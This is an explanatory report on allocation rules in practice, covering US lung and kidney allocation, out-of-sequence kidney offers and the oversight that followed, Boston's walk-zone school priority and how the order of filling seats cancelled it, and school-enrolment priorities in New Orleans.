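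In September 2023 OPTN's board told the committee to pursue other goals too, including wasting fewer kidneys and reducing departures from the match run. The committee was still working on this in the summer of 2024. OPTN's *Policies* (2025) lists the rule changes in effect up to mid-November 2025, and the composite score for kidneys is not among them.

Lungs have had such a score since 2023, and a dispute over it shows how much can depend on who makes the final decision. On 20 November 2025 the board voted to raise the weight of "placement efficiency", which favours patients closer to the donor, from 10% to 15% of the points. Every other weight shrank in proportion. The weight of expected survival on the waiting list, for instance, fell from 25% to 23.6%.

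A change of this size can reverse the order of two patients even when neither's condition has changed. If one has 40 points for medical need and other factors and 2 for efficiency, and another has 35 and 6, the first leads by 42 to 41 under the old weights. The new weights multiply the efficiency points by 1.5 and the rest by 85/90, so the second leads by 42.1 to 40.8. This example ignores the board's change to how distance translates into points.

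OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* gives the board's reasons for the change. The federal agency that oversees OPTN had found that more lungs were going to patients out of turn after OPTN adopted the composite score, and the board wanted shorter journeys, simpler logistics and better compliance. These aims are relevant to the purpose of allocation if they help more lungs reach patients while the organs are still in good condition. But the change also takes points from sick and hard-to-match patients, partly because organisations had not been following the ranking.

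OPTN's own lung committee unanimously opposed the change, according to a letter from the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) that 17 other patient groups supported. The foundation argues that the problem of lungs going to patients out of turn had largely resolved itself, and that the committee's modelling suggested more patients would die on the waiting list, particularly those who are hard to match.

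The board used an emergency procedure, so the new weights took effect while OPTN was still collecting public comments. In July 2026 the University of Pennsylvania's lung transplant programme was among those asking OPTN not to make the weights permanent.

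## Kidneys given to patients further down the list

A match run determines who gets a kidney only if the people offering it go down the list in order. In out-of-sequence allocation, they give the organ to a patient lower on the list without first offering it to those above. Yu, Husain and colleagues found in *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* (2026) that 4,595 kidneys were allocated this way in 2024, or 22.6% of those transplanted from deceased donors in the United States. In 2020 the number was 328.

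### How a kidney leaves the list

Non-profit organ procurement organisations recover donated organs and offer them to patients through the patients' hospitals. A hospital that declines an offer records the reason as a refusal code. If the organisation skips a patient without making an offer, it enters a bypass code instead. OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* lists five codes that can mark a departure from the list. They cover operational reasons, medical urgency in the donor, attempts at faster placement (two codes), and "other, specify", with a free-text box.

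Many departures from the list are open offers. The organisation offers the kidney to a hospital instead of a patient, usually a hospital known for accepting kidneys that others refuse, and the hospital may give it to any of its patients. Doctors whose patients were skipped may never learn that the kidney was available.

The hospital can then offer the kidney to its highest-ranked patient or to someone on a short list of patients it prefers for such offers. *Out of Sequence Offers* (Ashlagi and Roth, 2026) recommends that hospitals prepare a small group of patients who are ready to accept a less-than-ideal kidney quickly, but it also warns that open offers let a hospital pick favoured patients. Transplant specialists use the term "list diving" for when a hospital passes over its own higher-ranked patients for someone further down.

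Federal rules require procurement organisations to offer organs to patients in order of priority, not to hospitals. An exception allows a hospital to give an organ to a different patient if the organ would otherwise be wasted, for example because the intended recipient is too ill for surgery. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) quotes advice from the federal health department that this exception does not authorise procurement organisations to skip anyone.

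### The New York Times investigation

In February 2025 The New York Times published an investigation of how often officials skip patients on the waiting lists for all organs, based partly on a federal database. According to Online Journalism Awards' *‘Chaos’ In America’s Organ Transplant System*, the reporters found that officials had skipped patients in nearly 20% of transplants from deceased donors in 2024, six times as often as a few years earlier. Those organs went disproportionately to white and Asian patients and to college graduates.

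One of the patients skipped was Marcus Edsall-Parr, who was 15. He was first on the list for a kidney that matched him perfectly, but he did not get it. Organisations usually justify skipping patients by pointing to those who have already turned an organ down, which is hard to do when the patient skipped was first on the list.

The Times also counted more than 1,200 people who died after organisations had skipped them near the top of a list. Skipping caused at most that many deaths in this group, because some of these patients would have been too ill for the operation, or their doctors would have refused the organ.

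Lifebanc, in north-east Ohio, skipped patients more often than any other organisation. Over two years, it allocated 362 organs out of sequence, more than a third of its total, and 207 of them went to the Cleveland Clinic, according to Axios' *Northeast Ohio nonprofit gave organs out of order, NYT reports* (2025). Ten former employees told the New York Times that Lifebanc had hired senior leaders from the clinic and signed a contract with it for medical advisers, and that managers then told staff to give the clinic open offers. Lifebanc replied that it skips patients to reach hospitals more likely to accept.

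The 207 organs do not show which account is right, because a large nearby hospital that accepts many organs would receive a big share of open offers even from an organisation with no ties to it. The employees' testimony is stronger evidence of favouritism. A finding that the clinic got more open offers than equally willing hospitals at a similar distance would also be stronger evidence.

### Two kidneys from one donor

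The usual defence of skipping patients is that the kidneys are poor and would otherwise go unused. This is hard to check because the official quality score, the KDPI, leaves out much of what surgeons look at. To get around this, Yu and colleagues used the fact that most donors give two kidneys, which share the donor's age, illnesses and cause of death. If one kidney went to a patient in the normal order, the donor's general condition cannot be the whole reason the other did not.

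The researchers began with 92,258 kidneys transplanted from 2020 to 2024, and counted a kidney as out of sequence if a bypass code for skipping appeared higher on the match run than the patient who received it. If two kidneys from one donor go to the patients at positions 30 and 150, and the first such code is at position 100, only the second kidney counts as out of sequence. The researchers found 4,313 donors with one kidney given in sequence and the other out of sequence.

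| Year | All out-of-sequence kidneys | Those whose partner went in order | Position where skipping began | Hospitals offered the kidney before that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 328 | 97 | 393 | 14 |
| 2021 | 789 | 323 | 66 | 13 |
| 2022 | 2,089 | 881 | 46 | 13 |
| 2023 | 3,489 | 1,315 | 27 | 10 |
| 2024 | 4,595 | 1,698 | 28 | 10 |

The last two columns give medians for kidneys where the donor's other kidney was allocated in list order. The median position at which procurement organisations departed from the list order moved from 393 to 28, and the number of organisations doing so rose from 15 to all 56.

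The change in position probably overstates the change in behaviour. Most of the change in position happened between 2020, when there were only 97 such kidneys, and 2021, when OPTN reorganised the list around 250-mile circles, which may have brought patients from more hospitals near the top. The number of hospitals that received an offer before skipping began fell much less, from 14 to 10, though 10 is still few in a country with more than 200 transplant centres.

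Several other findings suggest that some patients would have wanted these kidneys. Their median KDPI was 55% in 2024, almost the same as in 2020, and about one in nine came from donors in the best fifth. When organisations began skipping patients before position 100, earlier refusals were more likely to be for reasons to do with the patient, such as medical unsuitability, and less likely to be for a fault in the kidney.

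The logistics of skipping did not look efficient either. Only 14% of the out-of-sequence kidneys went to the hospital that had just accepted the partner kidney, although one would expect an organisation in a hurry to try there. They also travelled further than their partners (a median of 164 nautical miles against 122) and spent longer in cold storage (24.1 hours against 19.4).

Some of this has innocent explanations. As Yu and colleagues acknowledge, a hospital that takes one risky kidney may not want to double the risk by taking the other. Two kidneys from one donor can also differ, and the national data do not record damage or unusual anatomy in just one of them. A possible sign of such differences is that 58% of the out-of-sequence kidneys were right kidneys, which surgeons often find harder to implant because the vein is shorter. If the side had made no difference, the figure would have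 been about half.

### Who received the second kidney

The two groups of recipients differed considerably:

| | Kidney given in order | Partner kidney given out of sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| White | 50.9% | 55.4% |
| Asian | 6.5% | 10.9% |
| Women | 43.1% | 33.9% |
| Private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| College degree | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| Transplant before needing dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
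| Median years on dialysis, for the rest | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Median age | 57 | 60 |
| Median position on the match run | 9 | 462 |

The share of Hispanic recipients was about the same in both groups.

Survival did not differ significantly. After adjustment for age, race, insurance and other characteristics, recipients of out-of-sequence kidneys died at 0.84 times the rate of other recipients (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 1.02). Their new kidneys failed at 0.87 times the rate (0.70 to 1.08). Yu and colleagues conclude that giving hospitals more freedom to choose a recipient did not make the kidneys last longer. The extra hours in cold storage also seem to have done no measurable harm.

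The pattern in the table could arise even if hospitals did not favor white, insured and educated patients. The people at the top of a match run have mostly waited longest, so anyone further down will tend to have spent less time on dialysis, whoever does the choosing. Waiting time is also related to race and insurance. A patient with good insurance and an attentive specialist often joins the list before needing dialysis, and so has few points. Black patients are more likely to have spent years on dialysis, which puts them nearer the top.

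Suppose that 40% of the patients in the first 50 places on a list are Black, and 32% of those in the next thousand. A coordinator who skipped the first 50 and chose at random from the next thousand, without knowing anyone's race, would on average produce a gap of eight percentage points, about the size of the real one. The gap between men and women may have a similar cause, because pregnancy can leave women with antibodies against many donors, and the formula gives patients points for such antibodies.

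Detecting deliberate selection would require comparing each recipient with the patient who would have accepted the kidney next if the organisation had kept to the list. Yu and colleagues instead compared recipients with the person who got the same donor's other kidney, who was usually much higher on the list. Their audit shows that the people who lose out when organisations leave the list have spent longer on dialysis, and more of them are Black and publicly insured. It cannot establish why a hospital chose a particular patient.

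In *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out‐of‐Sequence Kidney Allocation*, Parajuli, Leverson and colleagues (2026) examined 498 kidney transplants at their own hospital, the University of Wisconsin, between March 2021 and March 2024, 89 of which used out-of-sequence kidneys. The patients who received these 89 kidneys were older than the hospital's other recipients (59 against 55 on average) and had waited less time (996 days against 1,399). They were also less likely to have troublesome antibodies or to have had an earlier transplant. The racial makeup of the two groups was practically the same, with 19% of each group Black, and the difference in the share of women was not statistically significant.

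Parajuli and colleagues say the hospital was trying to match these kidneys to patients who could accept the risk. An older patient needs a kidney for fewer years, and a patient without antibodies is less likely to reject it. These are medical reasons, although the researchers could not confirm that doctors had applied them consistently. Four-year survival was similar in the two groups, but there were so few patients that the death rate among out-of-sequence recipients could have been anywhere from 0.38 to 1.94 times that of the others.

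There is little evidence that the racial gap in the national figures comes from which hospitals get open offers rather than from whom they choose. The Wisconsin data include only 17 Black patients among the 89, too few to support that inference. Yu and colleagues' figures also give it little support, because Black patients made up about a third of the recipients whether or not the second kidney went to the hospital that had accepted the first.

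### Whether skipping saves kidneys

Every hour that a kidney spends in cold storage makes it less likely to work, and every offer takes time. AOPO, the association of procurement organisations, describes skipping as a way to save kidneys that would otherwise go unused, and blames federal policies that give organisations and hospitals conflicting incentives. In OPTN's reply to the government, one of its committees similarly wrote that Medicare's regulators encouraged organisations to recover organs from increasingly complex donors, but the allocation system could not cope with such donors (OPTN, 2025). The surgeons' society was more critical. Shults (2025) reports in *ASTS Response to New York Times Article on Transplant Waiting Lists* that the society called for urgent action on the rise in skipping, but also for an analysis of the pressures behind it.

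Ashlagi and Roth explain why a fixed list can waste kidneys. The computer ranks patients using what doctors know about the donor before surgery. A biopsy may later show that a young donor's kidney is damaged, but the patients with priority for excellent kidneys are still first on the list. They can refuse the damaged kidney and wait for a better one. Each refusal takes time, and the older patients who might have accepted it are further down.

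Early refusals can also be a strong sign that a kidney will go unused. Hospitals often refuse a kidney for several of their patients at once. In research that Ashlagi and Roth cite, 28% of kidneys went unused overall, compared with 35% when one hospital had refused in this way before surgeons removed the organ, and 88% when five had. So a departure from the list at position 28, after ten hospitals have received offers, is not necessarily premature. Departures in Yu and colleagues' pairs are harder to defend, because at least one hospital had wanted a kidney from the same donor.

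OPTN reports that non-use of kidneys rose as skipping spread, though one might expect it to fall if skipping rescued many of them. The Times likewise concluded that skipping had not reduced waste or led surgeons to use more of the poorer organs. The trend alone does not prove that skipping fails, because organisations have also been recovering more kidneys of marginal quality. More of these would go unused under any procedure, and more might have gone unused without skipping. The organisations that skip most tend to handle worse kidneys, as OPTN's committee pointed out, but this is not evidence that skipping works, since it shows only when they skip.

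Yu and colleagues studied only kidneys that somebody received, and OPTN does not record open offers that no hospital accepts. Without data on these failed offers, nobody can say how often an open offer saves a kidney that the ordinary list would have wasted.

Whether skipping patients counts as favouritism or only as a breach of procedure depends partly on what would otherwise have happened to the kidney. The match run does not rank patients by their hospital's willingness to accept difficult kidneys, so patients at a willing hospital gain an advantage the stated rule does not give them. If the kidney would otherwise have been discarded, the purpose of allocation may justify that advantage, and the skipped patients have not lost a transplant. But if a skipped patient at position 40 would have taken the kidney, she has lost a transplant because of the hospital where she was listed.

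### An open route for difficult kidneys

Ashlagi and Roth would replace discretionary skipping with a list that changes as information arrives. After each refusal, the computer would recalculate who should get the next offer, using biopsy results, the reasons for earlier refusals and the time the kidney had spent in storage. Nobody would be skipped, because offers would follow the updated order, and patients could read the rule for updating it in advance.

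They also suggest offering a difficult kidney to several hospitals at the same time and giving it to the highest-ranked patient whose hospital accepts. If three hospitals receive offers for the patients at positions 40, 55 and 90, and only the last two accept, the patient at 55 gets the kidney. If the third hospital had received an open offer instead, it could have given the kidney to its patient at 90 or to someone at 900. Britain already has a version of this. After a few refusals related to the organ, its fast-track scheme offers the kidney to every participating centre, but there are only 12. Offering a kidney to every hospital in America would make surgeons waste a lot of time assessing organs that then went elsewhere, so each batch of offers would have to be small.

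Such a route would still involve value choices. Always offering a kidney next to the patient most likely to accept it would waste the fewest kidneys but favour the hospitals that already take the most risks. Ashlagi and Roth reject both that extreme and a long run of offers to hospitals that will almost certainly refuse. Choosing a rule between the two means deciding how much waste to tolerate for the sake of equal access. They want OPTN to test different rules in experiments, which would at least show the drawbacks of each.

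### When the record is wrong

Auditors can detect departures from the list only if people record them honestly. In December 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, warned that some people had not done so. Its letter (HRSA, 2025) describes a practice that a procurement organisation in the Midwest had reported to the agency.

Say a hospital accepts a kidney for patient G, who is fifth on the match run, and then decides to give it to patient H, a backup much further down. To make the record fit, the organisation typically changes G's "yes" to a "no". The final match run shows that G's hospital turned the kidney down for her, but not that it had first accepted the kidney and then passed over its own patient. An auditor would find no bypass code and no sign of list diving.

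HRSA found other entries that had changed oddly, such as refusals that later became acceptances. OPTN's final data keep only the last response for each patient, so researchers who use them cannot see the changes. Organisations also have 30 days to complete the record, and OPTN told the government that it has no reliable timestamps for events around the time of surgery.

The share of skipped organs with the vague code "other, specify" has risen substantially since 2021, according to a May 2025 letter from HRSA. The code also has innocent uses, such as when an organisation runs a second match and has to mark the patients whose hospitals refused the kidney in the first. Yu and colleagues included these entries only if the free text contained a term such as "open offer" or "aggressive". They warn that they may have undercounted, because in some open offers hospitals enter ordinary refusals for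 everyone above the recipient.

### Oversight since 2025

On 21 February 2025, five days before the Times published its article, HRSA (2025) ordered OPTN to produce a detailed plan by 31 March to bring allocation back into line with the rules. According to the awards entry, the authorities had done almost nothing until the newspaper got involved. OPTN says it began working with HRSA on the problem in August 2024.

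The order required OPTN to audit the use of "other, specify", define what counts as an offer, prohibit offers in batches, and let the public see how often organisations skip patients. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) explains that the agency also told OPTN to pause related work on the composite scores meant to replace the classes in the match run, so departures from the existing list delayed its replacement.

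In August 2025 HHS launched a public dashboard of out-of-sequence allocation, which it presented as a way to restore confidence. The first figures showed that 15.2% of all organ allocations in June were out of sequence, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*. The rate is probably higher for kidneys. HRSA's *Sample OPO Allocation Compliance Report*, which covers December 2024 to November 2025, gives medians across procurement organisations of 18.5% for kidneys and 15.5% for all organs. The organisation it describes is invented, so even these national comparisons need some caution.

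HRSA now produces such a report every month for each of the 55 organisations. One graph compares each hospital's share of the organisation's out-of-sequence organs with its share of all the organisation's organs. This is a useful first check on a relationship like the one between Lifebanc and the Cleveland Clinic. But the real reports are not public, because the numbers are small enough to identify patients.

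Public trust also matters because the supply of organs depends on people's willingness to donate. Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026) describes a fall in donations during this period. The fall cannot be attributed to skipping alone, because investigators had also raised serious concerns about patient safety.

By January 2026 a working group had drafted an expedited route for hard-to-place kidneys. The version in OPTN (2026) has thresholds for entry and time limits on decisions. OPTN's board also discussed letting several hospitals consider a kidney at once, with the final choice still following the match run, much as Ashlagi and Roth propose. A valid offer would have to go through OPTN's computer system, name a particular patient and carry a time stamp. If OPTN enforced that definition, a telephone call offering a hospital its pick of patients would no longer count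 as an offer.

In April the board heard that early data showed less skipping since 2025, which OPTN (2026) takes as a sign that closer oversight had already changed behaviour. That is plausible, but given the miscoded cases, someone should check that organisations are skipping fewer patients and not just recording fewer skips. Parts of the reform were still in development or on hold. The definition of an offer was on the board's agenda again in August, when OPTN (2026) planned a September vote on whether to send it out for public comment.

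## Boston schools: how the order of filling seats cancelled a priority

When procurement organisations skip patients on a match run, they depart from the computer's result. In Boston's public schools, the computer followed its program exactly, but the outcome still differed from the city's announced policy. From 1999, the city gave children who lived near a school priority for half of that school's seats. The program filled the seats in an order that left this priority with almost no effect, and hardly anyone noticed for more than a decade.

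### How children get their places

Boston used a procedure called deferred acceptance, which the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Each family ranks the schools it wants, and then:

1. Every child applies to the first school on her list.
2. Each school sorts its applicants by priority and breaks ties by lottery number. It provisionally holds as many children as it has seats for and rejects the rest.
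3. Each rejected child applies to the next school on her list.
4. Each school compares its new applicants with those it is holding and again keeps the ones with the strongest claims. It may now reject a child it was holding before.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until no school rejects anyone. Only then do the provisional places become final.

A priority is a rule that puts one group of applicants ahead of another. Boston gave first priority at each school to children already there, then to those with a brother or sister there.

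The city adopted deferred acceptance in 2005 to replace a procedure that penalised families for ranking schools honestly. The old procedure filled seats according to how high families had ranked a school, and used priorities only to choose between children whose families had given it the same rank. A family that put a popular school first and missed out could find its second choice already full, even if its child had a higher priority there than some of the children admitted. It was often safer to pretend that a less popular school was the favourite, and one parents' group advised its members to consider this. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006), in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, found that some parents were skilled at this strategy and others were not. The old procedure therefore favoured parents who understood it, even though it applied the same rule to everybody.

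Under deferred acceptance, no place is final until the process ends, so a child rejected by her first choice has the same claim to a place at her second as if she had listed it first. Boston could truthfully advise parents to rank schools in their real order of preference, because a failed attempt at a popular school would not reduce their child's chance of getting into the next one on the list.

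### Half the seats for the neighbourhood

In 1999 Boston stopped using race and ethnicity to assign children to schools. Many people wanted to go back to neighbourhood schools, but the school committee, which governs the district, cut the walk-zone priority from all seats to half. This priority went to children who lived within about a mile of the school.

According to the policy document, the priority was cut because, if it applied to every seat, local children could fill a whole school, leaving little choice for children with no school or too few seats nearby. The document also cited the interests of families who wanted a school within walking distance, and the superintendent at the time hoped the plan would satisfy both groups.

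A reserve is a share of places for which one class of applicants has priority. Since a local child qualifies for both reserved and open seats, the program also needs a precedence order, the order in which it fills the two kinds. The 1999 policy did not specify that order.

### Six applicants for four seats

Suppose a school has two walk-zone seats and two open seats. Six children apply, and their lottery numbers put them in the order W1, O1, W2, O2, W3, O3, where the W children live nearby and the O children do not.

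| Rule | First two seats | Last two seats | Local children admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No priority | W1, O1 | W2, O2 | 2 |
| Walk-zone seats first | W1, W2 | O1, O2 | 2 |
| Open seats first | W1, O1 | W2, W3 | 3 |

If the school fills the walk-zone seats first, it admits the same four children as it would with no priority at all. W1 and W2 take the reserved seats, though their lottery numbers would have got them in anyway. W3 then competes for an open seat against O1 and O2, who have better numbers. If the school keeps the same number of reserved seats but fills the open seats first, W1 takes an open seat, which leaves a reserved seat for W3, and O2 loses his place.

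A reserve that the program fills first guarantees local children a minimum number of seats. If the lottery had put all three O children at the top, only one local child would have got in without a priority, and the reserve would have raised that to two. The reserve has no effect when the lottery alone would have given local children half the seats, which is roughly what happens at a school where half or more of the applicants are local. A reserve that the program fills last adds to the seats local children win in open competition. Some Indian engineering colleges fill the seats they reserve for disadvantaged castes last. Dur, Kominers and colleagues explain in *Reserve Design* (2018) that an applicant there who qualifies without the caste priority takes a regular seat and leaves the reserved one for someone who needs it.

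A larger example separates two causes of the effect. Say 100 local children and 100 others apply for 100 seats, half of them reserved for local children, and good and bad lottery numbers are spread evenly across both groups. If the program fills the reserved seats first, 50 local children take them, and the other 50 must compete with 100 others for the open seats. These remaining local children are outnumbered two to one, and they also have the worst lottery numbers in their group, because those with better numbers took the reserved seats. With fresh lottery numbers they could expect about 17 of the 50 open seats, but with the old numbers they get none. The school admits 50 local children, the same as it would without a reserve, whereas filling the open seats first would have admitted 75.

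### What the records showed

The same four economists had first tested this on real applications in *The Demise of Walk Zones in Boston* (Dur, Kominers and colleagues, 2013). They used the rankings that families submitted from 2009 to 2012 for entry to K1 (age four), K2 (age five) and grade 6. They re-ran the assignment and reproduced 98% of the district's results. Then they changed the priority or the order of filling seats, while keeping every family's ranking and lottery number the same. Keeping the rankings fixed is reasonable because deferred acceptance gives families no reason to rank schools differently when the priorities change.

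The table shows the percentage of applicants who got a school in their walk zone.

| Rule | K1 | K2 | Grade 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No walk-zone priority | 46.2 | 47.2 | 39.1 |
| Half the seats, walk-zone seats first | 46.6 | 47.6 | 39.6 |
| Boston's actual rule | 47.2 | 48.5 | 39.7 |
| Half the seats, open seats first | 54.8 | 54.5 | 43.2 |
| Priority at every seat | 57.4 | 56.5 | 44.5 |

Boston's actual rule filled walk-zone seats first, except that children from outside the zone who had a sibling at the school tried for the open seats before the reserved ones.

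Abolishing the priority would have changed the assignment of only 3% of K1 applicants, while giving local children priority at every seat would have changed the assignment of 19%. The larger figure shows that a priority could make a difference, so families' preference for nearby schools does not explain the smaller one. The economists later repeated the calculation with 500 different lottery draws and got much the same figures.

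Reversing the order while still reserving half the seats would have moved K1 73% of the way from no priority to full priority. Over the four years and three grades, it would have produced about 1,400 more assignments to walk-zone schools than Boston's actual rule did. Dur and colleagues conclude that the fifty-fifty compromise was in practice "closer to a 10-90 system".

These changes would have moved places from some families to others without making families as a whole better off by their own rankings. Under each rule, 43 or 44% of K1 applicants got their first choice, and about a quarter got none of the schools they listed.

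It is less clear which order would have been right. Filling the open seats first produces a result well past the midpoint between no priority and full priority, probably because many schools have too few local applicants to fill both their share of the open seats and the whole reserve. In the example with four seats, it admits all three local children, as full priority would. Alternating between the two kinds of seat, with a separate lottery number for each kind, produces a result very close to the midpoint in K1 (51.7%), but it leaves slightly more children without a place and is harder to explain to parents. A third option, which fills half the reserved seats, then all the open ones, then the rest of the reserve, gives 50.7%.

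Dur and colleagues treat the midpoint as the natural meaning of a fifty-fifty compromise, and most people in Boston seem to have understood it that way. But the 1999 document said that half the seats had the preference and that "the remaining seats are open to students outside of the walk zone". It did not promise any particular number of local children, so someone could read it as a fair description of what the program did. The district did not defend the order in this way. When it learned of the problem, it proposed a change so that the priority would not cause "an unintended consequence that is not in stated policy".

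Reserving more seats for local children at one school can also reduce the number who get into a local school across the whole system. A larger reserve, or filling the open seats earlier, never reduces the number of local children admitted at the school itself. But a child displaced from that school applies elsewhere and may displace others. The economists construct a case with four schools and eight children in which one school reserves its last open seat, which lets in one local child. The child she displaces has a good lottery number and takes a second child's place at his neighbourhood school, and the second child then displaces a third. The number of children at a school in their walk zone falls from six to five. In Boston's data, however, the overall effect went in the expected direction.

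### From the audit to the vote

The problem emerged during a dispute about how far children should travel to school. In January 2012 Mayor Thomas Menino complained that a dozen children from one street might attend a dozen different schools, and called for a system that prioritised schools closer to home. Supporters of neighbourhood schools were puzzled, because local children already had priority for half the seats and a chance at the rest. A few suspected that not enough local children were getting in, but could not work out why.

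Two of the economists, Parag Pathak of MIT and Tayfun Sönmez of Boston College, had advised the district without pay since 2003 and had helped make the case for deferred acceptance. Dur and colleagues admit that the effect of the precedence order, which experts on the algorithm had missed for years, surprised them too. They found it by re-running the program under different rules, which they could do because the district had kept the rankings and lottery numbers.

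*Recommendation on Algorithm Processing*, the slides Pathak and Sönmez prepared for the school committee, reports that they first told the district about the problem with the order in June 2012, and told a 27-member committee advising the mayor in January 2013. The district immediately recommended the third option, filling half the reserved seats before the open seats and half after. The advisory committee preferred to keep the existing order and review it in two years.

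Pathak and Sönmez then urged the school committee not to wait. They illustrated the problem with a school that had 200 applicants and 100 seats, and argued that the existing program "secretly reduces" the share of local children while appearing to help them. They recommended alternating between the two kinds of seat and using two lottery numbers. They took no position on how large the reserve should be, telling the committee "this is up to you". It was sensible to leave the size to the committee, but the order of filling seats also affects how many local children get in, so choosing it was never a purely technical matter.

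The superintendent, Carol Johnson, drew a different conclusion from their findings and recommended dropping the priority altogether. In a letter for the meeting of 13 March 2013, she wrote that the priority did not help children attend schools closer to home, although people might have thought it did, and that the new system had to work "in an honest and transparent way from the very beginning". In the Jamaica Plain Gazette, Oliveira and Ruch (2013) called her recommendation a surprise change to the plan. The committee approved it that night by six votes to one. The one member who voted no did so because he had not been able to discuss an amendment about the number of seats.

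The same vote replaced the city's three large zones with a "home-based" plan, under which a computer gives each family a list of schools based on its address. Supporters of neighbourhood schools therefore lost a priority that had done little for them, but gained a plan that the district expected to place children in schools 40% closer to home.

### The case for nearby schools and the case for choice

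Menino argued that nearby schools help communities, because neighbours whose children attend different schools may never meet, and their children cannot study together or share lifts. Some parents also saw the priority as a safeguard. One Dorchester mother wanted it to guarantee a seat close to home, according to the Dorchester Reporter's *School assign plan okayed; but Connolly begs to differ*. City councillor John Connolly, who was running for mayor, said that 80% of families made a school in their walk zone one of their top choices. Supporters also had a strong argument from the 1999 policy. The city had promised local children an advantage that the program failed to deliver, so the obvious remedy was to correct the program.

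Supporters of choice replied that good schools were unevenly spread, so a stronger claim to nearby schools would most benefit families who already lived near good ones. The Metropolitan Area Planning Council, a regional agency, warned that any extra advantage for walk-zone children would probably harm Black and Hispanic children disproportionately, since they relied more on schools further away. It fought to keep the reserve and the existing order. Dur and colleagues suggest that the fifty-fifty split appealed to the more sophisticated supporters of choice because it looked like a concession but gave away almost nothing. Others wanted to end the priority. A co-chair of the advisory committee said that keeping it under the new plan could amount to "double-dipping", since the list of schools a family could choose from already depended on its address.

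Before the vote, Connolly reasonably asked why the committee should remove the priority if doing so would change nothing. Removal changed very little compared with what the program had been doing, but it also ended the prospect of a repair that would have sent several hundred more children a year to schools near home. Once the committee learned that the priority was not working, it had reason to either fix it or abolish it, but it could not determine from the audit which was better.

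Later research weakens the academic argument for long journeys to school. Angrist, Gray-Lobe, Idoux and Pathak (2024) used the partly random assignments in Boston and New York to compare similar children who did and did not travel to schools outside their neighbourhoods. Travel increased racial integration for those who chose it. In the 2022 version of the study, they reported little or no effect on test scores or college attendance.

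### Where the racial gap came from

The fault in the precedence order raises the question of whether the algorithm also caused Boston's racial inequalities. Laverde (2021), in *Unequal Assignments to Public School and the Limits of School Choice*, tested this with 8,869 applications for places for four-year-olds between 2010 and 2013. She measured a school's achievement by the share of its third-graders who scored "proficient" or "advanced" in the state mathematics test. On average, white children got places at schools where more than half of third-graders reached that level, while the figure for Black and Hispanic children was close to 40%.

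Laverde first used families' rankings to estimate how much they disliked distance and how much they valued each school apart from distance. She then used these estimates to predict how families would rank schools in different circumstances, and reran the assignment, changing one thing at a time.

| Change | Gap between Black and white children | Gap between Hispanic and white children |
|---|---|---|
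| Child lives at a white child's address | falls by 50% | falls by 46% |
| Family values schools and distance as white families do | falls by 32% | falls by 17% |
| No limits on which schools families can rank | no change | no change |
| No walk-zone priority | no change | no change |

The figures in the first row depend on what is assumed about older siblings when a family moves. Other assumptions give 46 to 55% for Black children and 43 to 51% for Hispanic children. Since moving also changes which schools a child may rank and where she has priority, Laverde removed those rules separately. That made no difference, so she attributes the effect to travel. White families tended to live closer to high-achieving schools. Other families often had to choose between a good school and a nearby one, even though the district offered free buses to children assigned to schools more than a mile away.

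The differences in the second row could reflect anything about a school that some families value more than others do, such as the languages it teaches or the race of its pupils and teachers. They do not mean that Black and Hispanic parents cared less about education.

This means the assignment rules, as Boston ran them, were not the main cause of the gap. As Laverde notes, the walk-zone priority could hardly have widened it, because the precedence order had cancelled most of the priority's effect. She did not test a walk-zone priority that worked, but she did compare Boston's assignments with a hypothetical system that sent every child to the nearest school with room. About four in five children would have gone to a different school. Among them, Black children's schools had average achievement of 39.4% under choice and 40.0% under the nearest-school rule, while white children's had 53.8%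 and 50.6%. If even that system would not have widened the gap, the planning council's fear about a modest neighbourhood priority looks overstated, at least for young children and this measure of achievement.

Test scores are a limited measure of school quality because they depend on which children attend a school as well as on how well it teaches. Laverde also considered hypothetical moves by one child at a time, so her results do not predict what would happen if thousands of families moved and the schools changed with them. A later version of her paper, *Distance to Schools and Equal Access in School Choice Systems*, revised in 2024, also uses measures of how much pupils' scores improved. Longer journeys still reduced Black children's access to highly rated schools, but Hispanic children tended to reach schools with high score growth under school choice.

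Geography also limited the city's new algorithm. An evaluation four years after the home-based plan began found that the plan had not counteracted Boston's racial and geographic disparities and had in some ways further reduced integration. The evaluation described the effects as "not alarming in their magnitude", according to the Dorchester Reporter's *Report asserts that assignment system fails city’s minority students*. Northeastern University's *Here’s what happened when Boston tried to assign students good schools* blames a shortage of top-quality schools in certain neighbourhoods, which a better rule for sharing out the existing seats could not have fixed.

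## School lotteries in New Orleans and Washington: who is placed ahead of the draw

In New Orleans, a priority for local children gave white children a clear advantage over Black children who wanted the same kindergartens, though a similar priority in Boston had almost no effect. The New Orleans rule was public, and a computer applied it to everyone alike. In Washington, D.C., a few well-connected parents bypassed the school lottery by asking the schools chancellor.

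### Rankings, priorities and lottery numbers

In 2012 New Orleans began assigning public school places through a central system, with a single application for each family. The city called it OneApp until 2021 and now calls it the NOLA-PS Common Application Process, or NCAP. For the 2018–19 school year, families could rank up to eight schools, and a computer assigned places by deferred acceptance, using priorities and lottery numbers as in Boston.

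Priorities could be combined. At a school that favoured siblings first and its geographic zone second, children with both came first, followed by those who only had a sibling there, those who only lived in the zone, and everyone else. Some priorities covered only part of the seats, such as the zone priority, which schools often limited to half.

Schools help decide which priorities they use, in what order and for how many seats, within state and district policy (Valant and Walker, 2023, *Setting Priorities in School Choice Enrollment Systems*). The table lists each priority, the usual reason for it, and the percentage of applicants who had it at their first-choice school in 2018. It leaves out children with a guaranteed place.

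| Priority | Usual reason | Kindergarten | Grade 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current school is closing | Make up for the disruption | 0 | 17.5 |
| Sibling at the school | Keep families together | 22.9 | 6.0 |
| Lives in the school's zone | Offer a local school and a short journey | 35.5 | 45.5 |
| Economic disadvantage | Widen access | 5.1 | 0 |
| Comes from an affiliated programme | Let children stay with the same provider | 2.5 | 0 |
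| Disability | Widen access | 1.0 | 0 |
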